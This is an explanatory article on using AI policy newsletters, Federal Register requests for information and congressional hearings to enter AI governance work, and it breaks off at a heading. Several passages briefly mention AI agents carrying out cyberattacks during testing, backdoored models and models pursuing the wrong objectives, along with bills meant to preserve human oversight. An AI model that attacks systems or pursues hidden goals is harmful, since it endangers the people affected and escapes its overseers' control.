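# Following AI policy newsletters, Federal Register notices and congressional hearings as a way into AI governance work

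## What does the advice say, and what is it meant to achieve?

AI governance work means jobs that shape the rules, policies and institutions for artificial intelligence, whether in government, think tanks, advocacy groups, research institutes or AI companies. "AI governance" is also the name of a field of study. The *AI governance* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as research on the norms, policies and institutions that could help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI.

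80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social effect, describes several kinds of work in *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023): government, research on policy and strategy, industry, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. It warned that advocacy and auditing had few openings at the time. Much of the work has little to do with legislation. In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours also counted shared norms, best practice and private contracts as policy, and it expected people to move between companies, think tanks, universities and government over a career.

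Most of the career advice concerns the United States, whose federal government has jurisdiction over the best-known AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* covers where the federal jobs are, including White House offices, departments such as Commerce (which runs the national standards institute and administers chip export controls), the personal offices of members of Congress, and the staffs of congressional committees. State governments and research contractors such as RAND also employ people to work on AI policy.

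People who want to work in AI governance often hear that they should subscribe to a few policy newsletters, follow the Federal Register and watch congressional hearings before they apply for anything. A policy newsletter is a regular email that reports or comments on what governments and companies are doing about AI. For example, Alex Friedland writes *policy.ai*, a monthly newsletter on AI, emerging technology and security policy, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The Federal Register is the US government's daily official journal of rules, proposed rules, notices and presidential documents. A congressional hearing is a public session in which a committee of the House or Senate questions witnesses.

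### Who recommends what

The most complete version of the advice comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship for people entering US technology policy and a free careers website, Emerging Tech Policy Careers. The site has become something of a standard reference. In September 2025, BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI governance, began telling readers of its own careers page, *US AI policy careers*, that Horizon's site was better.

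Horizon's guide "Testing your fit for policy careers" sorts activities into cheap, medium and high-effort tests. A cheap test takes a few hours or days and helps someone judge whether a kind of work suits them before they commit to an internship, a fellowship or a degree. This tier includes reading newsletters and policy reports, and following political news for a few weeks, which takes little effort on any one day. The guide cautions that cheap tests do not show what the job is like, and that policy reports often seem dull at first, so early boredom is weak evidence of a bad fit.

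Advisers who meet students at effective altruism conferences suggest a more demanding version, with two exercises that take a weekend each. In one, the student reads a law or government white paper of her choice on which most current work in a field depends, and writes down its strengths, its weaknesses and what she would change. The European Union's AI Act is more than a hundred pages long, though the adviser who chose it as an example recalled that the core was only twenty or thirty. The quality of the write-up hardly matters at this stage. The student should notice which parts held her attention and which questions she still wants to answer, such as how the EU's delegated acts work. In the other exercise, she listens to a parliamentary committee debating a topic she cares about, works out where the sides disagree, and drafts the speech she would give next.

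Some people who liked the idea still worried that beginners would draw the wrong lesson from struggling with it. Everyone finds legal drafting hard at first, and committee members assume a lot of context that newcomers lack. The exercise is also designed for a European-style committee debate, whereas members at a congressional hearing mostly question witnesses. The closer American equivalent is a markup, the session in which a committee debates and amends a bill.

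The advice to follow the Federal Register comes from B Cavello, a technology policy specialist. Cavello's "How to get into AI policy" points newcomers to newsletters and to the requests for information (RFIs) that agencies publish in the Register. Unlike a newsletter or report, an RFI invites the public to answer an agency's questions, usually before the agency has decided what to do.

80,000 Hours has published two quite different reading lists, some years apart. The older one, *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, has no date or named author, but its current version dates from 2021 or later, since it includes the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Suggested changes go to "niel" at 80,000 Hours, almost certainly Niel Bowerman. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019) announced that the organisation had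 hired him as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers. Newsletters come second on the list, after the introductory reading. Of the eight newsletters, Jack Clark's *Import AI* and CSET's *policy.ai* have the top rating of three stars, and the other six have no stars.

None of those eight appears in 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, a list of 57 resources from April 2026. The newsletters there are *Transformer*, Helen Toner's *Rising Tide*, Dean Ball's *Hyperdimensional* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*. They are in the last group of resources, along with three podcasts, after the courses, fellowships and organisations. Government documents, by contrast, have become more prominent. The older list had only one, the commission's report. In 2026, 80,000 Hours tells people to read US government strategies to test their interest, naming the White House's 2025 AI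 Action Plan and the national standards institute's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It also suggests that readers practise by writing a short summary of a think tank report and a response to it. The older list included think tank reports but didn't suggest writing about them.

Neither list mentions the Federal Register or hearings. But the 2026 list links to Cavello's piece and to Horizon's website, so a reader who followed those links would find the Register.

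TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, comes closest to recommending newsletters, Federal Register notices and hearings together. In its advice to engineers, TechCongress (2025) describes technology policy as a constant stream of reports, hearings, academic studies and industry views, and urges readers to start reading and writing early. That list does not include the Federal Register.

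The three-part advice therefore combines recommendations from several sources. Most versions include newsletters, while the Federal Register comes from Cavello and hearings come from TechCongress and the weekend exercises. All of it is based on experience. 80,000 Hours gathered what its own advisers recommend most often, and the weekend exercises grew out of what had worked for one person early in their career. That is a reasonable basis for a suggestion that takes a weekend to follow, though it would be a weak one if the suggestion took a year.

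### Four aims

Advisers recommend this reading for at least four purposes, and they seldom say which they mean. A newcomer may want to test her interest, become conversant in the field, find a niche, or find something to act on. An hour of reading that serves one of these purposes well may do little for another.

Testing interest is the most modest of these aims, and Horizon's low-effort tier and the weekend exercises are meant for it. But reading can mislead in both directions. A dull report may put off someone who would thrive in a congressional office, where, according to 80,000 Hours, political and relationship-building skills matter as much as knowledge of the subject. Someone who happily reads three newsletters a week has learned nothing about how they would cope with long hours, low job security and a working culture built on networking. A reader who enjoys the material has reason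 to try something that takes more commitment, such as an internship, while one who dislikes the first text has reason to try a different one.

80,000 Hours has itself used the term "cheap tests" more loosely. Its *Policy and political skills* applies it to both a conversation of a couple of hours and an internship of a couple of months. It adds that people will often have to take a job in the area to find out whether it suits them, and be ready to switch after a year or more. An internship may be a small commitment compared with a law degree, but it is not a cheap test in Horizon's sense, and a student who reads both guides could easily confuse the two meanings.

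Becoming conversant takes longer. It means knowing the terms, the actors, the live proposals and the main disagreements well enough to follow and join a discussion among practitioners. 80,000 Hours asks for something close to this when it says that government roles require "enough fluency to engage seriously" with the technology and the debates about it. It wants applicants to know in outline how AI systems work, what people are currently proposing, and what the main technical and political disagreements are, though it does not expect them to be machine learning researchers. People can learn most of this by reading. Reading is less useful for gaining what 80,000 Hours calls institutional knowledge, such as who the key staffers are and what is politically possible in a given month, and the organisation concedes that people learn much of this on the job.

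Becoming conversant in AI policy takes more than a weekend because proposals and actors keep changing, so TechCongress recommends reading regularly. The habit continues on the job. Miles Brundage wrote in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy careers* that even as a manager with a calendar full of meetings, he set aside a fair bit of time to read and explore. But a newcomer's knowledge can remain shallow if she learns from newsletters what every prominent expert thinks about a bill without forming an opinion of her own. The weekend exercises guard against this better than a subscription does, because the student has to write down her own view before she looks up anyone else's.

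The advisers disagree most about finding a niche. TechCongress wants newcomers to settle on a policy domain early and let it guide what they read, and it assures them that an early focus will not limit them later. In a related argument on the forum LessWrong, henryj's *Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"* (2025) says that "AI policy" means little on its own, because policy is a pipeline that runs from ideas through advocacy to implementation, and what a person should do depends on which part interests them. By contrast, *The US AI policy landscape*, from 80,000 Hours, warns people early in their careers against focusing too narrowly on AI roles. It argues that career capital, meaning the knowledge, skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs attainable, usually matters more at that stage. It adds that an intern in Congress will not get to specialise in AI risks.

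The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can read narrowly and apply broadly. Somebody who follows export controls closely can still take an internship answering constituents' letters about farm policy, and she will be more useful to the office when a chip bill arrives. But a person with only a few hours a week has to choose between the general newsletters and the documents of one subfield. The choice may be easier for people with technical training. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes people with quantitative backgrounds as badly undersupplied in governance and policy work, so they can start from a skill they already have and read to find the places that lack it.

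The last aim is to find something to act on, and timing matters more for this aim than for the others. In early 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, a federal office that coordinates computing research issued a request for information (RFI) to collect the public's views. Comments closed on 15 March. Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly 67*, an issue of a newsletter for US policy professionals, covered the submissions after that date. A subscriber who first heard of the request from that issue was too late to comment, though the delay would hardly have mattered if she only wanted to become conversant in AI policy.

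Responding to an RFI is only one way to start. For people drawn to research, 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023 writing analyses of existing policy work, or taking up a neglected question, and sending the result to people in the field for feedback. It said that spending a month or a bit longer on this can make sense, but that much more is unlikely to be a good idea without funding or really encouraging feedback.

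Reading plays a smaller role in this aim than in the other three, because it only gives newcomers an occasion to produce work of their own. Dean Ball's account of his own start, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Work* (2025), doesn't mention reading. He began writing about AI policy and sent his work to many people until one of them hired him. He also worried that his career was not a template worth following.

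## What can a newcomer learn from AI policy newsletters?

The newsletters that advisers recommend differ in purpose. Some report the week's events in Washington, some summarise research, and some argue for a position. A newcomer who picks two at random may learn a lot about chip software but miss that Congress is considering a bill.

### What each one covers

Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has written *Import AI* since 2016. Advisers recommend it to policy people, but it is mainly a digest of research. Clark summarises a few papers or announcements, adds a paragraph to each on why it matters, and ends with a short piece of science fiction. In *Import AI 482* (November 2026), he covered a Chinese benchmark for software on Huawei chips, a test of whether AI agents can judge their own uncertainty in experiments, a start-up, and a dataset for identifying drones. None of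 these items was about a bill, a rule or an agency's decision. Clark discussed policy in his comments, for example pointing out that better software could help Chinese chips close the gap that US export controls are meant to keep open.

Some issues cover more policy. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) went through 23 proposals from the think tank IFP for handling the automation of AI research, and *Import AI 473* included a RAND paper on American strategy. A regular reader will pick up the technical vocabulary and see why officials might care about a research result, but won't learn who is sponsoring which bill. The newsletter also comes out regularly. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) warned that paternity leave from Anthropic might cause gaps, but he then published 47 more issues in about a year.

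Clark's position at Anthropic matters when reading his newsletter. In two of the four items in issue 482, an Anthropic model ranked first or in the top two on a benchmark Anthropic didn't create, and the issue doesn't mention that Clark co-founded the company. The results may well be right, but a newcomer should know who chose them.

*Transformer* is a journalistic newsletter edited by Shakeel Hashim, formerly of the *Economist*, with Veronica Irwin reporting from Washington. It publishes features, opinion pieces and a weekly briefing. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, examined the filings of a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation and found that it had received no new donations in the last quarter. Official documents rarely explain who is paying for a campaign, who has changed sides, or which member is still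 negotiating. The reporting also includes the writers' own judgments, such as Hashim's conclusion that the fund had "placed the wrong bet on the future".

On its website, *Transformer* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its main funder. It says that funders neither choose nor review its stories, and that it discloses the relationship when it reports on them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has been its publisher, but on 23 October, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) announced in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that *Transformer* would become an independent organisation, and invited foundations to support it. The funding statement predates the split, so a reader should check it again once the new organisation has its donors.

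CSET's *policy.ai* appears to have stopped. It is still listed as monthly on the website, but in July 2026 the newest issue there was Friedland's last, from 13 November 2025. CSET wrote at the time that it looked forward to resuming in 2026. Newcomers who find the newsletter through 80,000 Hours' older reading list will find only an archive.

The archive is still worth an hour, because few newsletters focused so clearly on what the government was doing. In his last issue, Friedland (2025) explained the Pentagon's overhaul of how it buys weapons, nine planned supercomputers, and a Commerce Department programme to promote exports of American AI. He also told readers about Commerce's open request for information on the export programme, which they had fifteen days to answer before comments closed on 28 November. Newcomers now have one fewer place to hear about such requests in time to respond.

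The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, mostly uses its newsletter to send out its own research and annual reports, with occasional news of its programmes. The newsletter is little help for following events, but it shows people drawn to research what finished work in the field looks like, which the weekly newsletters can't do.

The remaining three newsletters are mainly opinion, each written by one person. Dean Ball's *Hyperdimensional* is valuable partly because he was the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to his *Biography*. Over the winter of 2025–26, Ball wrote about state AI laws, children's use of AI, and the prospect of AI systems automating AI research. He posted roughly once a week then, and has since cut back to two or three posts a month.

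In July 2026 Ball joined OpenAI to lead a policy team. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he promised that nobody at the company would approve his posts and that he could disagree with it in public, though he might have to keep quiet about lawsuits and confidential plans. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and readers shouldn't count on Ball for a frank view of that case. He also writes for his team's blog at OpenAI, which he described in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) as carrying its authors' views, not the company's.

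Helen Toner, who works at CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, writes *Rising Tide*. Her essays appear irregularly and tend to take one disputed question and explain where the disagreement lies. They suit a newcomer who knows the vocabulary and wants to form a view, but they don't replace a regular news source.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase* has the opposite problem, since it includes nearly everything. His weekly round-ups, which reached 195 in November 2026, are so long that they need a table of contents. *AI #162*, for example, reported that a judge had granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March in Anthropic's court case against the Department of War, and that the government had not yet appealed. This update is hard to follow for anyone who hasn't read the previous week's post. A beginner is probably better off choosing two sections from the contents list than starting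 at the top.

### Do they all come from the same circle?

These newsletters have ties to many of the same institutions. Coefficient Giving is *Transformer*'s main funder. Under its old name it paid for CSET's launch in 2019, and it has also been a large funder of GovAI and of 80,000 Hours, which recommends several of the newsletters. Clark worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, Ball works at OpenAI now, and Toner was on its board. Hashim used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The writers also read one another. Friedland's last issue cited a post in which Ball suggested changes to the export programme, and Ball had drafted the order that created the programme. A newcomer could easily mistake agreement among these people for agreement across the field.

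The usual reply is that the newsletter writers disagree, sometimes angrily. One dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed a bargain over preemption that Ball and another writer, Anton Leicht, had urged on AI safety advocates. Clark's company, Anthropic, was circulating a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Ball told Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", a view that is hard to reconcile with licensing AI models before anyone has been harmed.

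The newsletter writers disagree about what governments should do, but most start from the premise that AI may soon transform society. *Transformer*'s stated founding view is that the chance of this is large enough to take seriously. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years. Clark wrote in October that AI systems able to build their own successors could become possible in 2027. A congressional office that thinks of AI mainly in terms of local jobs or electricity bills may not start from that premise, and a newcomer who has read only these newsletters could be slow to see why.

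The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is further from the circle. In a post on its blog, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argued for light regulation that would meet the main concerns without holding back innovation. *Tech Policy Press*, which has its own newsletter, is another option, though it may offer less of a contrast than it seems to. In an article there, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argued that the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents happened during research and testing, before any model's release, so regulators should oversee how companies develop AI as well as what they sell. *Transformer*'s readers would find most of that familiar, but they might not have met the civil liberties side of the debate, which MacCarthy and Beier bring in by quoting a lawyer from the Brennan Center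 for Justice.

### Following one item to its source

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter issue published on 4 December 2026, led with a comparison of three proposals in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE, which Hashim considered the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

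The item is short, and it assumes a lot. A newcomer would have to look up at least these terms and names:

| In the item | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discussion draft | Text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill |
| CAISI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models |
| Independent verification organisation | An outside body that would check models instead of the government |
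| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems |
| Pacing | Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | The House members behind SAFE; Maloy is the Republican |
| Schiff; Trahan | The senator behind MONITOR; the House member behind FRONTIER |

Hashim writes that all three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but then describes SAFE as giving powers to CAISI. A newcomer who looks up CAISI will find that it has existed since 2025. It is unclear whether SAFE would create a new body or strengthen an existing one, which is a good reason for someone interested in how agencies work to read the draft.

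The newsletter links to Representative Beyer's own website, so the reader sees the sponsors' account before the legal text. Searching Congress's public database would not help, because a discussion draft has no bill number. The proposal was also less new than it seemed, because the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had announced an outline from the same three members on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim calls SAFE a discussion draft once, but afterwards calls it a bill, like the other two.

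On the most important point, he quotes the draft directly. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". He infers that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is reasonable because research without people is hard to reconcile with meaningful human oversight. But this is still his inference, and he cut some words from the middle of the first quotation. He also leaves out which companies the power would cover, whether CAISI would need evidence of danger before using it, and what would happen to a company that refused. A reader should look for those answers in the draft before repeating in an interview that SAFE would let the government ban automated research.

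Hashim says SAFE's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. He does not mention a nearer deadline, the end of this Congress in early January 2027. A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by its end lapse. Unless Congress moved within weeks, the sponsors of all three proposals would have to start again with new members and new committee chairs. He may have left this out because people who work in Congress already know it.

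Londono's post predates the SAFE outline but covers the same question of what Congress might pass. He gives most weight to the president's veto, which is also missing from Hashim's item. He thinks members who want heavy regulation will have to settle for something lighter, because the administration prefers a light touch. Hashim describes the administration quite differently, writing that MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the government is already doing. The administration's own orders and notices would be more useful than a third commentator for judging which description is closer to the truth.

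## What do Federal Register notices and congressional hearings add?

Whether the Trump administration takes a light touch with AI or already approves models before release is partly a question of fact. A newcomer can check it against primary sources, such as Federal Register notices and congressional hearings, instead of relying on someone else's account. Both are free to follow, though they take more patience than a newsletter.

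### How the Federal Register works

The Federal Register comes out every federal working day and contains four types of document. A presidential document is usually an executive order or a proclamation. A proposed rule is a regulation an agency wants to adopt, published for comment. A final rule is the regulation as adopted, with the date it takes effect and the agency's replies to the main comments. A notice is nearly anything else, including meetings, grant competitions and requests for information (RFIs). Newcomers can easily overrate notices, because an RFI doesn't oblige anyone to do anything and many RFIs never lead to a rule.

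Most Federal Register documents go on public inspection the working day before publication, where anyone can read them online before they are official. This gives lobbyists and reporters a head start, but few other people look. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy put out a request for information on AI in September 2025, readers opened it 249 times during public inspection. The published version's page had 13,200 views by the following June.

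Each request for comments has a docket, an online file on Regulations.gov that holds the notice, any supporting documents and the comments themselves. The comment period ends at the hour printed under "Dates". The agency has to consider significant comments on a proposed rule and respond to them in the final rule, but it doesn't have to respond to comments on a request for information (RFI).

On FederalRegister.gov, anyone can search by agency, document type and comment deadline, and subscribe to a search by email for free. Searching all agencies for "artificial intelligence" returns many documents that mention it only in passing, so a beginner might start with OSTP and two parts of the Commerce Department: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A free tracker, *RFIs & public comments*, lists notices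 whose title or abstract mentions AI, so it would miss a notice about chips that never used the term. In mid-May 2026 it listed one open request, about using AI in early clinical trials, with 14 days left to respond.

The web version of the Federal Register is fine for learning about a policy, but it is not the legal edition. Anyone quoting a notice in published work should check the official PDF, which each page links to.

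### Two requests for information

OSTP's RFI of 26 September 2025 is good to practise on because it is short and anyone can follow most of it. The agency line names OSTP, a White House office that advises on science and doesn't regulate companies. The "Action" line reads "Request for information", so OSTP wasn't proposing a rule. In the summary, OSTP asked which federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. Comments were due by 27 October, which gave the public 31 days.

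The next thing to look for is the agency's authority for making the request. OSTP cited the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House had told it to issue this request. The plan had followed an RFI earlier that year, so a newcomer who reads both requests and the plan can see one round of public comment lead to a policy, which then led to another round.

The background section shows that OSTP already thought most existing rules assume a human makes the decisions. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five categories, from rules that merely fit AI badly to rules that target it directly. It also wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation", which might surprise a reader who knew the RFI only as a deregulatory exercise.

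In its six questions, OSTP asked respondents to name the AI activity that a rule was holding back, cite the rule by its place in the federal code, and say which waivers or exemptions agencies could use more. It did not ask whether AI needed new rules, though respondents could still argue that it did. A newcomer who knows how hospitals buy software, for example, would have had more to offer than someone with general opinions about AI.

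OSTP invited companies, industry groups, academics, and state, local and tribal governments to respond, and it received 793 comments. The Register page gives only the total, so readers have to open the docket to see who wrote them. OSTP said that it would not reply to individual submissions and that no response would commit it to anything. Tracing the RFI's influence requires looking for later agency actions that refer to it, which is slow and often inconclusive.

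The follow-up is much easier to see in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January. CAISI, part of NIST, issued the request and gave the public 60 days to comment, until 9 March. Unlike OSTP, CAISI cited statutes as its authority. Those statutes cover research, best practices and help for industry, so the request was likely to lead to guidance rather than a binding rule.

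CAISI asked 24 main questions in five groups and marked nine of them as priorities for respondents short of time. It also said it didn't want comments on topics such as ordinary chatbots or people misusing agents for cyberattacks. The background section is a decent introduction to the subject. It distinguishes between attacks on a model, hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective without any tampering. Readers who learned those distinctions in January were better prepared for the summer's news about AI agents breaking into computer systems.

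By late May, NIST had published a summary of the responses. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are slowing adoption, and that existing cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards. Peter Cihon, who co-wrote the summary, was also the contact person in the January notice. Notices list names like his with a phone number, which gives newcomers some of the institutional knowledge they lack.

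### What happens at a hearing

Committees normally announce hearings on their websites at least a week in advance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the page for a hearing on 14 July, is a typical example. It lists the time, the room and the only witness, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and links to the formal notice and the online repository where House committees post testimony.

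Witnesses submit a written statement beforehand and usually have about five minutes to summarise it aloud. Members then question them, generally for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. Afterwards, members can send the witness more questions in writing, known as questions for the record. The answers appear in the printed record, often long after press coverage has ended. They can be more precise than anything said at the hearing, because the witness has had time and staff to prepare them.

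Video is usually on the committee's website the same day. The official transcript commonly takes months and goes on govinfo.gov, the government's publishing site. Last year's equivalent of the July hearing is there as U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). In the meantime, news sites sometimes publish their own transcripts, such as Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Witnesses' employers also post material. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) has the video and written testimony from a January hearing of the same committee, but it covers only one witness's side.

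### The July hearing: testimony and questions

A month before Kessler testified, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic. In a letter of 12 June, the department said Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June.

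None of this is in Kessler's written statement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and its enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669. He argued that his officials had more cases than they could handle, and that penalties had already risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also covered tariffs and Chinese software in cars. The hearing's full title included "the AI Arms Race", but the statement mentions AI only in that title.

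The members' questions brought out much more. As S&P Global (2026) reported, Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said that was CAISI's job. Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

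Someone preparing for a job in export controls needs both the testimony, which is the better source for what BIS wanted from Congress, and the questions, which better reveal what BIS had left out. The budget figures are less interesting than the exchange about Anthropic, but they show where BIS expects to hire.

Accounts of the hearing also emphasized different parts of it. S&P Global led with the missing review. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* led with Kessler's statement that a very small number of the chips had gone to China. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) focused on his suggestion that the restrictions were a move towards common standards for reviewing models. Representative Young Kim's press release covered her own questions, including whether Chinese companies could get American-designed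 chips through overseas subsidiaries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). A newcomer who read only one of these accounts would miss much of the hearing.

### Do hearings inform members or serve display?

Political scientists have found that hearings do both. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2022) studied 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that different types of witness supply different amounts of analytical information, and that committees change whom they invite as political conditions change. Mclaren's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, identified partisan incentives as the most important influence. Ban, Park and You later argued in their book *Hearings on the Hill* that close competition for control of government gives party leaders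 and interest groups more say over what members hear. Because witness lists are political choices, a newcomer can't assume they are a fair sample of expert opinion.

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored statements by members of Congress on how far they were sending a political message instead of seeking information. Grandstanding was more common among minority-party members when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, and in committees on subjects where the president holds most of the power, such as foreign affairs. Grandstanding also seems to help members win votes. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park used transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found that members who grandstanded more went on to win a larger share of the vote.

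Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how existing policies are working. They also suggest that media coverage encourages it. If that holds for AI, a newcomer will usually learn more about policy from a hearing on an agency's budget than from a televised one on the dangers of chatbots. But the data in these studies end in 2016 or 2018, before AI became a regular subject for Congress.

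The July hearing had several of the conditions for grandstanding. It took place in a foreign affairs committee, with Democrats in the minority in Congress and a Republican in the White House. Yet Democrats' questions got Kessler to talk about how the Anthropic letter came about, so a question that embarrasses the administration can also produce a useful answer.

Political display at a hearing can also be informative. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on 30 September that the chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, used to promote a bill he had not yet introduced. The bill would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Viewers learned what Hawley planned to do next, though little about agents that they couldn't have read elsewhere.

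### Policy made outside the official record

On 5 June 2026 the Register printed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump had signed three days earlier. He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He also specified that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models.

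A reader who stopped there would have concluded that the administration favoured light regulation. A week later Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Export regulations allow BIS to do this either by publishing in the Register or by notifying the company directly, and it chose to notify Anthropic directly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described a published control as something BIS could still adopt later. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce both imposed and lifted the controls by letter, so the executive order is the only part of the story that certainly appeared in the Register.

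The framework is not public either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's own list of the records, which Protect Democracy posted online. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The lawsuit has established that the framework exists, when it was finished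 and how long it is, but not what companies have to do.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the use of export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. That slightly overstates the conflict, because the order says only that its own section creates no power to require licences, and Commerce relied on separate export control law. Kessler's answer to Bera in Congress, that BIS could restrict models if companies did not follow the voluntary route, is stronger evidence for Conner's view. Hashim's description of a government that already approves releases fits the facts better than Londono's description of a light touch, at least for the most capable models, though a newcomer who read only the executive order would have concluded the opposite.

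The Register can also make policy look stricter than it is. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But as Mayer Brown noted, the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing the rule. A newcomer should check whether the agency still enforces a rule before describing it as current.

Other sources fill some of the gaps. Newsletters covered the June shutdown as it happened, for example in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask for its legal authority and technical evaluations, and published their request in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Court filings are also useful because a lawsuit can force the government to explain legal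 reasoning it hasn't given elsewhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada brought such a suit over the June letter.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU publishes its laws in the *Official Journal*, and the European Commission takes comments on its plans and drafts through its Have Your Say website. Draft delegated acts, the secondary rules that fill in the details of laws such as the AI Act, are usually open for four weeks. The European Parliament streams its committee meetings. In the UK, the government posts consultations and calls for evidence on GOV.UK, and Parliament publishes its debates in Hansard. Select committees question ministers and experts much as congressional committees do, and publish the transcripts. When they open an inquiry, they also invite written evidence from anyone, including newcomers.

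## Does this reading help someone get hired?

Nobody seems to have measured whether following newsletters, notices and hearings improves someone's chances of getting a job in AI governance. A fair test would compare similar applicants who had and hadn't done the reading, but the large fellowships don't publish the data needed for that. They do publish their criteria and selection stages, so we can work out where reading could make a difference.

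### What employers say they select for

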